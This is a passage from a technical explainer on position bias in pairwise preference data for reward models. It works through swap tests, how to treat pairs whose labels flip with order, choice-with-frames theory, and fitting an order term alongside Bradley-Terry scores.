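Δ + ½(b_i − b_j).

The position effect cancels out only if b_i equals b_j. If response i in the earlier pair (Δ = −0.2) gains 1.5 from being shown first and response j gains only 0.5, response i wins 78.6% of labels when first and 33.2% when second, an average of 55.9%. The worse response wins overall even though each response comes first half of the time, and collecting more labels with the same balance would not correct the error.

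One response could gain more than another from being shown first if a hurried rater reads the first response carefully and skims the second. Skimming would do little harm to a response that opens with its conclusion, but more to one that builds up to it. Balancing the order would not make the comparison fair, because the response that builds up to its conclusion would gain much more from coming first.

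*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports that position decided between 8% and 84% of items across its 27 runs, with a median of 40%. In the four sets of runs that allowed a comparison, the share was 42% when a model judged its own text against a human's and 41% when it judged another model's text. The position effect therefore seems not to depend on whether the judge wrote the text, but it could still vary with a text's length, its layout or where its main point appears.

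A developer can look for such differences by running the swap test separately on different kinds of pairs, such as those with one long and one short response. If the estimates of b vary widely, a single constant describes the judge poorly, and balanced labels are less trustworthy for those pairs.

### What datasets and evaluations report

Published protocols differ in how precisely they describe presentation order. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes it unusually clearly. Sixteen annotators compared pairs of long research reports, with the labels "Report 1" and "Report 2" assigned at random, independently for each pair. The annotators had to read Report 1 in full, then Report 2, before comparing them side by side. Enforcing a reading order helps ensure that every annotator reads Report 1 first and makes it harder to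 skim one report, but it doesn't remove the position effect.

Teams that use LLM judges can more easily collect judgments in both orders. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, repeats each comparison with the responses swapped, then computes an overall score for each response and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses both orders equally often, randomly chooses the letters that label the options, and varies the wording of the prompt, so the results depend less on any one position, letter or phrasing.

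"Randomized" can describe how the models are chosen or how their responses are assigned to sides. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes its votes as coming from "anonymous, randomized battles" and explains how it samples the two models. Randomizing which model goes on the left requires a separate step. The site concentrates votes on models of similar strength because those comparisons are the most uncertain. Position can also most easily change the winner in those comparisons, so assigning sides at random is especially important there.

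Recording which response was shown first is as useful as randomizing the order. Copilot Arena logs which model was on top for every vote, and its ranking data code the top model as +1 and the bottom model as −1. Anyone with those records can check whether the order was balanced, estimate b or repeat the analysis for a subset. A shared dataset should also state whether anyone reordered the responses after the vote.

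The figures for HelpSteer3-Preference show why this information matters. On its scale from −3 to 3, where positive values favor Response 2, the average preference over all 40,476 pairs is −0.003. But the average for the 8,857 coding pairs is −0.128, which favors Response 1 and is about six standard errors from zero, while the averages for the other three subsets slightly favor Response 2. HelpSteer3-Preference describes the position bias as low and suggests that uneven sampling of models between positions, or annotator bias, could explain the remaining bias. If a coin flip had decided the order of each coding pair, uneven sampling would be very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

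## What to do when the two orders give opposite labels

When a developer labels every pair in both orders, some pairs will get opposite labels. The developer can call each flipped pair a tie, drop it or average its two labels. The choice can affect much of the dataset. In the running example, where Δ is 0.4 and b is 1, 58.8% of pairs flip. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs, and the verdict changed for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B.

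### Ties, averages and dropped pairs

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording a pair as a tie when the two orders give opposite labels. Qi (2026) did this in *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* when comparing a new chatbot with an older one. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, compared 500 pairs of responses in both orders on five criteria, and a chatbot won a pair only if it won in both orders. Qi recorded all other results as ties, including those where the judge had called a tie in one or both orders. Ties made up 38.0% to 66.4% of the results, depending on the criterion.

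A developer who labels these pairs as ties still has to decide how to use them in training. Leaving ties out, as NVIDIA did when it trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, is equivalent to dropping flipped pairs. Giving each response half a win is equivalent to averaging. The choice can change the win rate considerably. On relevance, the new chatbot in Qi's study won 29.8% of pairs, lost 18.2%, and tied on the rest. Its win rate is 55.8% if each tie counts as half a win, and 62.1% without the ties, which Qi removed for the significance tests.

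Both calculations put the same chatbot ahead, because a tie adds half a win to each side. Only the size of the lead differs between the rules, but a reward model learns from that size.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, averaged the probabilities that the judge gave each response in the two orders. They then trained the reward model on these averages, such as 60% for one response and 40% for the other. A developer who has only labels, without probabilities, can get the same effect by storing the label from each order as a separate record. If the two labels disagree, each response is "chosen" once, and the combined loss is lowest when their scores are equal.

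*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which picks the best of several candidate solutions, instead chooses a winner at random when the two orders disagree. This suits a tournament, where one candidate must advance. For training, a random choice gives the same win rate as averaging but adds noise, so a developer in the running example would need about 2.5 times as many pairs to estimate the win rate equally precisely.

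| Rule for flipped pairs | Pairs kept | Response i wins | Gap a Bradley-Terry fit would read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, or half a win each | 100% | 57.8% | 0.32 |
| Random winner | 100% | 57.8% | 0.32 |
| Drop | 41.2% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| *Order-free preference* | | *59.9%* | *0.40* |

Averaging makes the gap too small and dropping makes it too large.

Averaging also makes better use of a judge's declared ties. Suppose a judge calls a tie when response i comes first and picks i when it comes second. The evidence favors i, and averaging gives it three quarters of a win, while Qi's rule records a tie. Cai and colleagues left declared ties out of their main analysis and reached the same broad conclusions when they counted them as half wins. They caution that a judge may call ties more often in one order than the other, in which case the ties carry information about position.

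### Why dropping doubles the gap

The 69.0% follows from the model with a position term. Response i survives as the winner only if it wins from both slots. Its odds of winning are e^(Δ + b) when it comes first and e^(Δ − b) when it comes second. If the two labels are independent,

P(i wins both times) / P(j wins both times) = e^(Δ + b) × e^(Δ − b) = e^(2Δ).

The position effect cancels, so the log-odds among the remaining pairs are exactly 2Δ. In the example, they are 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 69.0%. The gap doubles because two independent labels that agree are stronger evidence than one.

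A developer can correct for the doubling by replacing r_chosen − r_rejected with 2(r_chosen − r_rejected) in the training loss, so that the fitted gaps match the order-free ones. The factor is 2 for every pair and every judge, however large b is, whereas the shrinkage from averaging depends on both b and Δ. If the model holds, dropping the conflicting pairs therefore has an advantage over averaging when several judges with different position effects label one dataset. If the surviving pairs are mixed with ordinary single-order labels, only the surviving pairs need the factor of 2.

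The cost is lost data, and the losses fall mainly on close pairs. The share of pairs that survive is

cosh Δ / (cosh Δ + cosh b),

which is 41.2% at a gap of 0.4 and 94.7% at a gap of 4 when b is 1.

It's also possible to drop verdicts on single criteria without discarding the whole pair. *CriterAlign* (2026), a method for judging which of two pieces of code people would prefer, has a judge compare them on many separate criteria, then drops the verdicts that depend on order. This removed 25,464 of 75,177 verdicts, or 34%. (The reported size of the remaining pool, 55,511, doesn't fit these figures.) After filtering, the share of verdicts favoring response A fell from 44.4% to 40.3%, and the share favoring B rose from 31.5% to 42.0%.

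The more even split shows that the filter removed a lean toward A, but it gives little evidence about whether the remaining verdicts are right. The filter keeps a verdict only when the same response wins in both orders, so the split among the kept verdicts mostly reflects which slot the preferred responses started in.

### Judges that always give the same answer

The 2Δ result depends on independent randomness in the two labels. A judge with no randomness and b = 1 gives the same verdict in both orders only if the gap is larger than 1 in either direction. The table shows the share of pairs that remain after dropping those with opposite labels.

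| Gap Δ | Judge with independent randomness | Judge with no randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.3% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 41.2% | 0% |
| 2 | 70.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 94.7% | 100% |

Such a judge gives the pair in the running example opposite labels every time it sees both orders, so dropping removes the pair however many times the developer repeats the test. It also removes every other close comparison from the training data. In the remaining pairs, the better response always wins, so the labels don't distinguish a gap of 1.5 from a gap of 5.

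Judges with no randomness are common. The four small models that Shaik and colleagues tested gave identical verdicts on every repeat, and many developers run their judges at temperature 0. The share of pairs such a judge flips depends on how close the responses are. If the gaps in a dataset follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2, a judge with no randomness and a b of 1 flips 38% of pairs. If the standard deviation is 0.5, as it might be when both responses come from the same model, the judge flips 95%. Dropping the flipped pairs could then leave the reward model with few examples of the fine distinctions it must make when scoring responses from a single model.

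Dropping pairs whose label changes with the order still leaves some information about small differences. Suppose citing a source adds 0.3 to a response's score, and one response is better by 0.8 on everything else. If that response also cites a source, the gap is 1.1, both orders give the same label, and the pair is kept. If neither response cites one, the gap is 0.8, the two orders give opposite labels, and the pair is dropped. Across many pairs, winners will therefore cite sources more often than losers, so the reward model can learn that citing sources helps, but it will have trouble learning how much.

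Averaging plain labels also loses the preference in close pairs. A judge with no randomness gives each response one win, so the 57.8% in the running example becomes 50%. The reward model then wrongly learns that the two responses are equally good. If the pair is dropped instead, the model learns nothing about them directly.

When the judge's probabilities are available, they can resolve opposite labels. At temperature 0, a judge that gives response i a probability of 80.2% in one order and 35.4% in the other always answers "i" in the first and "j" in the second, but its probabilities still show that it favors i overall. Averaging them, as Lee and colleagues did, gives 57.8%. Converting them to log-odds before averaging recovers the order-free gap of 0.4, as splitting a numerical score does. This works only if the probabilities are informative, and they may not be if the judge writes out its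 reasoning first, because it may then put almost all the probability on one answer.

Whichever rule they use, developers benefit from keeping both labels and the order that produced each one. If the dataset contains only the rule's result, nobody can later restore the dropped pairs or distinguish a label that flipped with the order from a declared tie.

### Treating the order as a frame

Economists face a similar problem when people's choices depend on how the options are presented. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, write each choice as depending on a set of options A and a frame f, which is information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice, such as the order of candidates on a ballot. For a preference label, A is the two responses and f is their order.

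They also describe an observer who sees the choices and knows that frames matter but can't see which frame applied. Anyone who works with only the "chosen" and "rejected" columns is in this position. The observer can list which options a person sometimes chooses, but can rank i above j only if the person chooses i in every frame. If the person sometimes chooses each, the observer can't tell whether the person leans toward the first slot or the second.

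One of their examples shows why a flipped pair may not be a tie. A person goes down a list and takes the first option that is good enough, or the last option if none is. With two responses, this person picks the first when both are good enough and the second when neither is, so the label flips with the order even if one response is better. If only one is good enough, it wins in both orders.

Such a rater would favor the first slot for good pairs and the second slot for poor ones. Under the tie rule, a reward model would learn only two levels, acceptable and unacceptable, even if the rater considered some acceptable responses much better than others. Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating this kind of apparent indifference as real, since someone who controlled the order would still want to put the better option first. A developer who recorded the order could at least see that the favored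 slot changes with the quality of the pair.

### Ranking only what no order reverses

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a cautious way to judge what is better for a person whose choices conflict. Option x ranks above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. They call this relation P* and prove that it makes as many distinctions as possible without overruling a choice. They mention choices that depend on the order of a list as a natural application.

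For two slots, Bernheim and Rangel's relation P* ranks response i above response j if i wins in both orders, and it leaves flipped pairs unranked rather than tied. Counting a flipped pair as half a win for each response trains the reward model to score the two equally, so dropping the pair is closer to P*. But a reward model gives every response a score, so it will still rank the responses in dropped pairs, based on what it learned from the other pairs.

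Their definition has to be adapted for noisy labels, because almost any response will occasionally lose. A natural version ranks i above j if i wins more than half the time in each order. In the running example, i wins 80.2% of the time when first but only 35.4% when second, so the pair remains unranked even with unlimited data. The log-odds model ranks i higher because it also assumes that the first slot helps both responses equally. Without that assumption, these labels alone give no basis for ranking the pair.

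One of Bernheim and Rangel's guarantees also fails for ordinary preference data. They prove that P* never forms a circle, with a above b, b above c and c above a. The proof assumes that the data include choices from every finite set of options, so a choice among all three would break the circle. They show that a circle can arise when the data contain only the three pairs. Most preference datasets contain only pairs, so perfectly order-consistent labels can still form a circle, which no single set of scores could fit.

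The framework allows developers to use evidence that one label is better than the other. A developer could exclude choices made under conditions that confuse or manipulate the rater and apply P* to the rest. For example, if an interface log showed that a rater never scrolled to the second response, the developer could discard that label and keep the one from the other order. This would resolve some flipped pairs without treating them as ties, but it requires information about how the rater made each choice.

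### When consistent raters can stand for the rest

Usually each rater sees a pair in only one order, so nobody can observe who would have flipped. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what a researcher can still learn about the people who would have made the same choice either way. They make four assumptions:

- The frame doesn't change which option a person prefers.
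- The frame a person sees is unrelated to how that person would choose, as when a coin flip decides the order.
- Anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option.
- The frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction.

Suppose the order effect favors the first slot. Under these assumptions, a rater who chooses the response in the second slot must be consistent, because the order effect favors the other response. In the running example, 35.4% of raters choose i when it is in the second slot, and 19.8% choose j when it is. Consistent raters therefore make up 55.2% of the total, and about 64% of them (35.4/55.2) prefer i. The remaining 44.8% pick whichever response comes first.

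This differs from the 69.0% after dropping because Goldin and Reck assume each rater has a fixed habit, while the 2Δ derivation assumes chance affects each label separately. Both assumptions fit the same win rates but predict different results if every rater judges the pair in both orders.

| Result over both orders | Independent chance in each label | Fixed habits |
|---|---|---|
| i wins both times | 28.4% | 35.4% |
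| j wins both times | 12.8% | 19.8% |
| First slot both times | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| Second slot both times | 7.0% | 0% |
| i's share of the consistent pairs | 69.0% | 64.2% |

Learning about everyone else also requires assuming that raters' sensitivity to the frame is unrelated to their preferences. Goldin and Reck expect this assumption to fail in many settings. In one of their models, people choose carefully only when enough is at stake, so the people who follow the frame are the ones who care least about the outcome.

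The same thing happens if position adds a fixed amount to each rater's score gap. Suppose raters' personal gaps vary around 0.4 in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and being first adds 1. Then 59.9% of raters prefer i, including 64.2% of consistent raters but only 54.6% of those whose choice depends on order, because their personal gaps are close to zero. Estimating the overall preference from consistent raters alone would therefore exaggerate i's lead.

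Without that further assumption, the data show only that between 35.4% and 80.2% of raters prefer i. If the frame can also push people in opposite directions, the range widens to between 15.6% and 100%.

Whether position pushes in one direction depends on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5's flips in *BayesJudge* went almost entirely to the second slot. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the first slot twice for 38 pairs and the second slot twice for 68, so position seems to have pushed it in different directions on different pairs. Pooling judges can break the assumption even if it holds for each of them. When the largest PaLM 2 model tested by Lee and colleagues chose the same slot twice, it was the first slot 94% of the time. For the two smaller models it was the second slot 91% and 99% of the time. (The 99% also shows that the smallest model, which chose the same slot twice for 56% of pairs, was not simply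 guessing.)

Some evidence suggests that consistent human raters judge differently from the rest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. For 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

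These annotators rated similar prompts with different wording, not swapped pairs, so the result may not apply to order effects. Part of the difference could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, filtering by consistency changed whose judgments counted, and Ghafouri and colleagues say whether it improves reward models is still an open question.

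Goldin and Reck suggest learning about people who follow the frame by matching them with consistent people who have similar observable characteristics. This may not work well for annotators, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained little or none of the variation in consistency.

The other way is to change how much the order affects raters without changing what they prefer. A developer could give a random half of the raters more time and see which responses the additional consistent raters choose. But extra time might also let raters notice a factual error and change their preference, so this would work best for pairs whose differences are easy to see.

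### Does the slot matter to value?

All of these approaches assume that the slot a response appears in has nothing to do with how good it is. Bernheim and Rangel's test is to imagine delegating the choice to someone else. A person choosing a car for you can ask whether you like red or green, because the car will be the same color whoever chooses it. Features of the act of choosing don't carry over like this, so they shouldn't count as part of what you get.

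By this test, a response's position is part of the rating procedure. A chatbot user usually receives one response and never learns whether a rater saw something similar on the left or the right. The exception is a product that shows several drafts in a fixed order, which makes position part of the user's experience. The developer of such a product might want to know how good a response is as a second draft, but would need to ask raters a different question from the one used in most preference tasks.

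A critic could object that the first response changes how the rater understands the second. A clear explanation may make a terse one easier to follow, or a correct answer may expose an error in the other. The rater is then responding to information as well as position. Salant and Rubinstein exclude cases in which the supposed frame affects an option's value, such as a matchmaker choosing someone's partner, where the value of the match depends on both people.

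A rater who reads both responses before choosing has the same information in either order. The user will see only the chosen response, so any advantage it gained from being compared with the other isn't part of its value to the user. Earlier turns of a conversation can change a response's value, but they are part of the prompt, which is the same for both responses.

The objection does weaken the assumption that both responses gain equally from a given position. A terse answer might gain a lot from following a clear explanation, while the explanation gains nothing from following the terse answer. Neither dropping flipped pairs nor balancing the order would cancel this difference.

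A tired rater may choose the first response because it seems satisfactory, without reading the second. Position then decides the label, even though the rater doesn't care which response comes first. The label is weak evidence of which response the rater would prefer after reading both, so dropping the pair is better than treating the two responses as equal. But if raters lose attention mostly on long responses, dropping these pairs will leave the reward model with fewer long responses to train on.

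A swap test can also miss limited attention. In another of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person considers only the few options that attract attention first and picks the best of those. If headings or bold text draw attention to one response, the rater may read it first in either slot and choose it both times. Because the two labels agree, no rule for flipped pairs would catch the problem, even though the rater never considered the other response.

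### If the rater has no settled preference

The objections so far assume that the rater has a preference and that position obscures it, which Ghafouri and colleagues argue is often untrue. They draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions to distinguish three kinds of answer: a genuine preference, a preference the person constructs on the spot, and a "non-attitude", which comes from someone with no view on the matter. They add a fourth category for errors in the task itself, such as a misread response.

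Ghafouri and colleagues take their examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Among 44 repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors and one as a genuine preference that had not fully settled. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, and the categories required judgment.

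They list order consistency as one of four tests for a genuine preference, but their data contain single ratings and no swapped pairs. They also acknowledge that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Unstable preferences should therefore be most common for close pairs and for questions about values.

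If order helps create the preference, it is unclear what an order-free preference would be, because people always read two responses in some order. A person who prefers i after reading i first and j after reading j first may have two real preferences, one for each order, rather than a single underlying preference that position has distorted.

One reply is that Δ summarizes how the rater chooses across the two orders, as the midpoint of the two log-odds, and doesn't have to describe anything in the rater's mind. Bernheim and Rangel similarly argue that choices in general can guide decisions because they are choices, whether or not they reveal a deeper objective. Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, training on that weak preference can be defensible.

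Averaging the two orders' log-odds and averaging their probabilities both treat the orders equally but give different answers. If no hidden preference exists, neither average is the true preference. The two averages always agree on which response is ahead, so the choice between them affects only the size of the reward gap.

A pair of opposite labels can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference. A rater who picks the first slot because both responses seem equally good will produce a flipped pair, and so will a rater who has no view on the question. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that adding parameters to a noise model doesn't solve this, because the two cases need different treatment. Training on equal scores is reasonable for the first rater. For the second, they would exclude the label or give it less weight. Repeating the question later or asking raters to explain their choice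 might help tell the two cases apart.

The objection matters less for an LLM judge that stands in for human raters. The developer wants to know what people would prefer, so it makes little difference whether the judge has a preference that doesn't depend on order. To decide how to treat pairs whose labels flip, the developer can test which treatment best predicts human labels collected in balanced order.

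## Estimating the position effect alongside the reward

Averaging the two orders makes the score gap too small, dropping flipped pairs makes it too large, and both methods need two labels per pair. A developer who recorded the display order can instead estimate the position effect b while training the reward model, which keeps the effect out of the scores. This needs only one label per pair, provided the order varied in the right way.

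### Davidson and Beaver's model

In 1977, Davidson and Beaver added an order effect to the Bradley-Terry model. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives the example of taste tests, where people may prefer a sample simply because it came first.

The model gives each response i a positive strength π_i. With no order effect, i beats j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). Davidson and Beaver multiply the strength of whichever item comes first by a number γ:

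P(i wins when first) = γπ_i / (γπ_i + π_j),

P(i wins when second) = π_i / (π_i + γπ_j).

The odds that i wins are therefore γπ_i/π_j when it comes first and π_i/(γπ_j) when it comes second. A response's score is the logarithm of its strength, so the log-odds are Δ + ln γ and Δ − ln γ. This is the same position-term model used so far, with b = ln γ. A γ of 1 means no position effect, and a b of 1 means a γ of about 2.72.

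In the running example, response i is 1.49 times as strong as response j. Its odds of winning are 1.49 × 2.72 = 4.06 to 1 when first and 1.49 / 2.72 = 0.55 to 1 when second, or 80.2% and 35.4%. The log-odds are 1.4 and −0.6, and half their sum and half their difference recover the two unknowns:

Δ = ½[1.4 + (−0.6)] = 0.4,

b = ½[1.4 − (−0.6)] = 1.

With many responses, software finds the scores and b that make the observed labels most probable. At those values, as Butler and Whelan describe, the model predicts the observed number of wins for each response and for the first slot. The estimate of b therefore accounts for which responses came first, unlike a raw count of first-slot wins.

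### Adding b to the training loss

A neural reward model needs only a small change to the standard loss:

1. Store the slot with each label. Write z = +1 if the chosen response came first and z = −1 if it came second.
2. Add zb to the score difference, so that the loss becomes −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected + zb).
3. Update b together with the network's weights.
4. After training, score responses with r alone.

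As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, a reward model computes one number for each response, usually from the network's internal state at the final token. The position term b is outside the network, so the developer can discard it without extra work.

The extra term b changes how much each label affects the scores. Suppose the reward model scores response i at 2.0 and response j at 1.6, and b is 1. The model then gives i an 80.2% chance of winning from the first slot, where a win produces a loss of 0.22, but only a 35.4% chance from the second, where a win produces a loss of 1.04. The second-slot win moves the scores more than three times as far because i won despite the rater's lean toward the first slot. Each label also moves b, up if the first slot won and down if the second did.

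Search companies already train ranking models this way. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) studies "two-tower" models, which predict whether a user will click on a search result, and cites systems at Airbnb, YouTube and Yandex. One network, the relevance tower, scores the result's content, and the other, the bias tower, scores its position on the page. The model adds the two scores during training, but the live search engine uses only the relevance tower.

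The learning rate used for the rest of the network may be too low for b. Adam, the most common training algorithm, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at most in one step. At a rate of 0.00001, which is typical for large networks, b could move only about 0.02 in 2,000 steps. A developer can give b a much higher learning rate of its own, or start it at the value from a swap test.

The position term removes the distortion but can't recover the information lost to the position effect. Even if the developer knows b exactly, estimating the gap in the running example takes about 24% more labels than it would with a rater who has no position effect. If b were 2, it would take 2.2 times as many.

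### When the data can separate b from quality

A single pair shown in one order gives one log-odds, such as 1.4. That could be a reward gap of 0.4 plus a position effect of 1, or a reward gap of 1.4 with no position effect. Showing the pair in both orders separates the reward gap from the position effect, but other designs can too.

*DIAL* (Cai and colleagues, September 2026) gives an exact criterion for identifying the position effect b when a judge compares a set of responses that each have one fixed score. Each comparison is a step from one response to another, counted as +1 if it starts from the response shown first and −1 if it starts from the one shown second. If the comparisons link all the responses together, b is identified exactly when at least one loop of steps has a nonzero total.

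The criterion works because the score gaps around a loop cancel. For the loop from X to Y to Z and back to X, the gaps sum to (s_X − s_Y) + (s_Y − s_Z) + (s_Z − s_X) = 0. The log-odds around the loop therefore add up to b times the total count. A pair shown in both orders is the shortest loop, with a total of 2.

Suppose X, Y and Z have scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, and b is 1. The developer shows each pair in only one order.

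| Display | Gap | Log-odds that the first response wins |
|---|---|---|
| X first, Y second | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Y first, Z second | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Z first, X second | −1.0 | 0.0 |

The log-odds add up to 3.0 and the loop's total is 3, so b is 1. If X had come first against Z instead, the last step would count as −1 and its log-odds would be −2.0. The log-odds would then add up to 1.0 and the total would be 1, so b would still be 1. An odd number of +1s and −1s can't add up to zero, so three responses with one display per pair are enough to find b, whichever response comes first in each pair.

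Identification means that unlimited labels would be enough to recover the parameters. In practice, each of the three displays needs many labels to give a usable estimate. If the developer had only three labels and the first slot won all of them, the best-fitting b would be infinite. Infinite estimates also arise when one group of items has won every comparison with the rest. Butler and Whelan show how to detect such cases in advance. Mattos and Ramos avoid infinite estimates with a prior, an initial assumption that very large values are unlikely.

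Suppose a team always shows its new models' responses before its baselines' and never compares two new models or two baselines. Every loop then alternates between new models and baselines, so the +1s and −1s cancel and b is not identified. The team could add 1 to every new model's score and subtract 1 from b without changing any prediction, so collecting more labels with the same design wouldn't help.

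Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, describes the general form of this failure, in which an effect can't be separated from the scores because it equals the difference between fixed attributes of the two items. Here the attribute is whether the model is new (1 for a new model, 0 for a baseline). The effect of response length can't be separated from the scores for the same reason.

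The team could fix the design by swapping the order of some pairs or by comparing two new models with each other. Suppose model N beats the baseline with log-odds of 1.4 and model M beats it with log-odds of 1.1. Both came first against the baseline, so the difference of 0.3 is the true gap between N and M. If N then comes first against M and wins with log-odds of 1.3, the extra 1.0 must be b. The estimate of b would depend entirely on the comparisons between N and M, so the team would need plenty of them.

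Yan's simulation shows that a model can correct for the order effect even when no pair appears in both orders. Each pair was compared once, with the lower-numbered item first. The ordinary Bradley-Terry scores stayed wrong however many items Yan added, while the model with an order term did much better. With many items and only a few comparisons between any two of them, the estimate of the order effect has a small bias, which Yan shows how to correct.

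### One pair per prompt

Most preference datasets contain no loops, because each prompt has only two responses and each response appears in only one comparison. If every response had its own unrestricted score, no number of such labels would identify the position effect b. A reward model can still separate b from quality because it computes scores from the text, so similar responses get similar scores.

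Suppose 1,000 prompts each have one response with a worked example and one without, and the pairs are otherwise alike. Each pair gets one label, and a coin flip decides the order. The response with the example wins 80.2% of the time in the 500 or so pairs where it comes first, and 35.4% in the rest. The reward model can't distinguish the two groups of pairs, so it has to give both the same score gap. Only b can account for the difference between their win rates, and the best fit is again a gap of 0.4 and a b of 1.

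Hager and colleagues prove a version of this finding for search. They show that a two-tower model can approximately recover the position effect without ever seeing the same search result in two positions, as long as the relevance score changes smoothly with a result's features and results with similar features appear in different positions. The possible error shrinks as those similar results become more alike.

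To separate the position effect from the reward, preference data need similar pairs in opposite orders. If the data contain a detailed answer shown before a terse one, they should also contain a similar terse answer shown before a detailed one. Random order supplies these matches automatically, but a fixed order may not, even with a shared reward function. If new models always come first and have a recognizable style, the reward model can learn to reward the style and leave the position effect, b, at zero.

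Hager and colleagues also describe a second problem, which can arise even when b is identified. If the reward model misses something that raters care about, and responses with that quality tend to come first, the estimate of b includes the effect of that quality. Suppose raters value accuracy, the reward model can't detect it, and the first response is better by 0.5 on average because it tends to be more accurate. If the true value of b is 1, the estimate would be about 1.5. Hager and colleagues found no such distortion when the model described user behavior perfectly, and they propose reweighting the data when it doesn't. Randomly assigning positions prevents the link between position and the quality the model misses.

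Fitting across many pairs also helps with judges that run at temperature 0. Such a judge has no randomness on any one pair, but its preferences differ between pairs that look alike to the reward model, and this variation acts as noise. The fitted b is measured relative to that variation. It will be smaller for a reward model that predicts the judge poorly, so it needn't match an estimate from repeated verdicts on one pair.

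### A separate effect for each judge

Some judges favor the first response and others the second, so a single b for a whole panel would be wrong for most of its members. DIAL gives each judge its own b and its own set of scores. It assumes the scores mostly follow a ranking common to all the judges, with a few shared patterns of disagreement. It then uses a small set of human comparisons to adjust the common ranking towards human preferences, because a judge with no position effect can still disagree with people.

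Sharing a ranking also helps identify b for judges with little data. Fitting a judge separately on 20 chatbots requires estimating 19 score differences and b from that judge's comparisons alone. If the other judges have already established the common ranking and one pattern of disagreement, a new judge's comparisons are needed to estimate only three numbers: its weight on the common ranking, its weight on the pattern of disagreement, and its b.

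Cai and colleagues first tested DIAL on simulated data with ten items and four judges, where one item in each pair came first 75% of the time. With 20,000 judgments, the typical error in the estimated position effect, b, was 0.039, compared with 0.68 for methods that assume b is zero. When they added variation between pairs that the model didn't allow for, the error fell from 0.37 with 400 judgments to 0.11 with 12,800.

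In a harder version of their test on real verdicts, they kept only 5% of the swapped comparisons and added eight artificial judges to the five real ones. The artificial judges picked the first response 90% of the time regardless of its content, which corresponds to a b of about 2.2. With so few swaps, nearly all their votes favored whichever chatbot came first in the design.

The artificial judges made both a pooled Bradley-Terry ranking and a version of DIAL without position terms worse at predicting human choices. The full version of DIAL stayed stable on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, and on Chatbot Arena it did so even as the share of swapped comparisons fell to zero. This is possible under the loop criterion because the data covered 189 of the 190 possible pairs of chatbots and so contained many loops of three.

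These results are strong for ranking a few chatbots with LLM judges, but they are weaker evidence for neural reward models. A neural reward model has to score responses it has never seen, and its estimate of b depends on similarities between different pairs instead of on loops.

Separate position effects are harder to estimate for individual people, who label far fewer comparisons. The median annotator in Community Alignment labelled 67, which would give a standard error of at least 0.24 for that person's position effect, b. A sensible compromise is to pull each person's estimate towards the group average, letting it differ only as far as that person's labels support.

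### Workers who sometimes ignore the content

Adding b to the log-odds assumes that a rater weighs quality and position together in every choice. In factorBT, Bugakova and colleagues assume instead that a worker judges the content on some occasions and ignores it on others. If worker k judges the content with probability c_k, then

P(i wins) = c_k σ(Δ) + (1 − c_k) σ(x · r_k).

The list x contains irrelevant features of the display, such as which response is on the left, and r_k measures how strongly worker k reacts to each of them. The fit estimates c_k and r_k for every worker along with the scores.

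The two models differ most on pairs with a clear winner. Suppose a worker ignores the content 30% of the time and then always picks the first response. With a score gap of 4, the better response wins 98.7% of the time when it is first but only 68.7% when it is second. The additive model with a constant b of 1 would put these figures at 99.3% and 95.3%. Either model can easily handle a worker who always picks the first response. In the additive model, that worker's b grows until the labels hardly affect the scores. FactorBT mainly helps with workers who are careless only some of the time.

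Bugakova and colleagues checked factorBT on simulated workers before turning to real data. The estimated scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones, and the estimates of how often each worker judged the content had a correlation of 0.81. The estimated reactions to irrelevant features were less accurate, at about 0.5. (They also list a ranking accuracy of 0.51, which is close to chance and hard to square with a correlation of 0.92.)

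For the real judgments of reading difficulty, the paper shows factorBT's lead over the other methods only in a chart and gives no numbers, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

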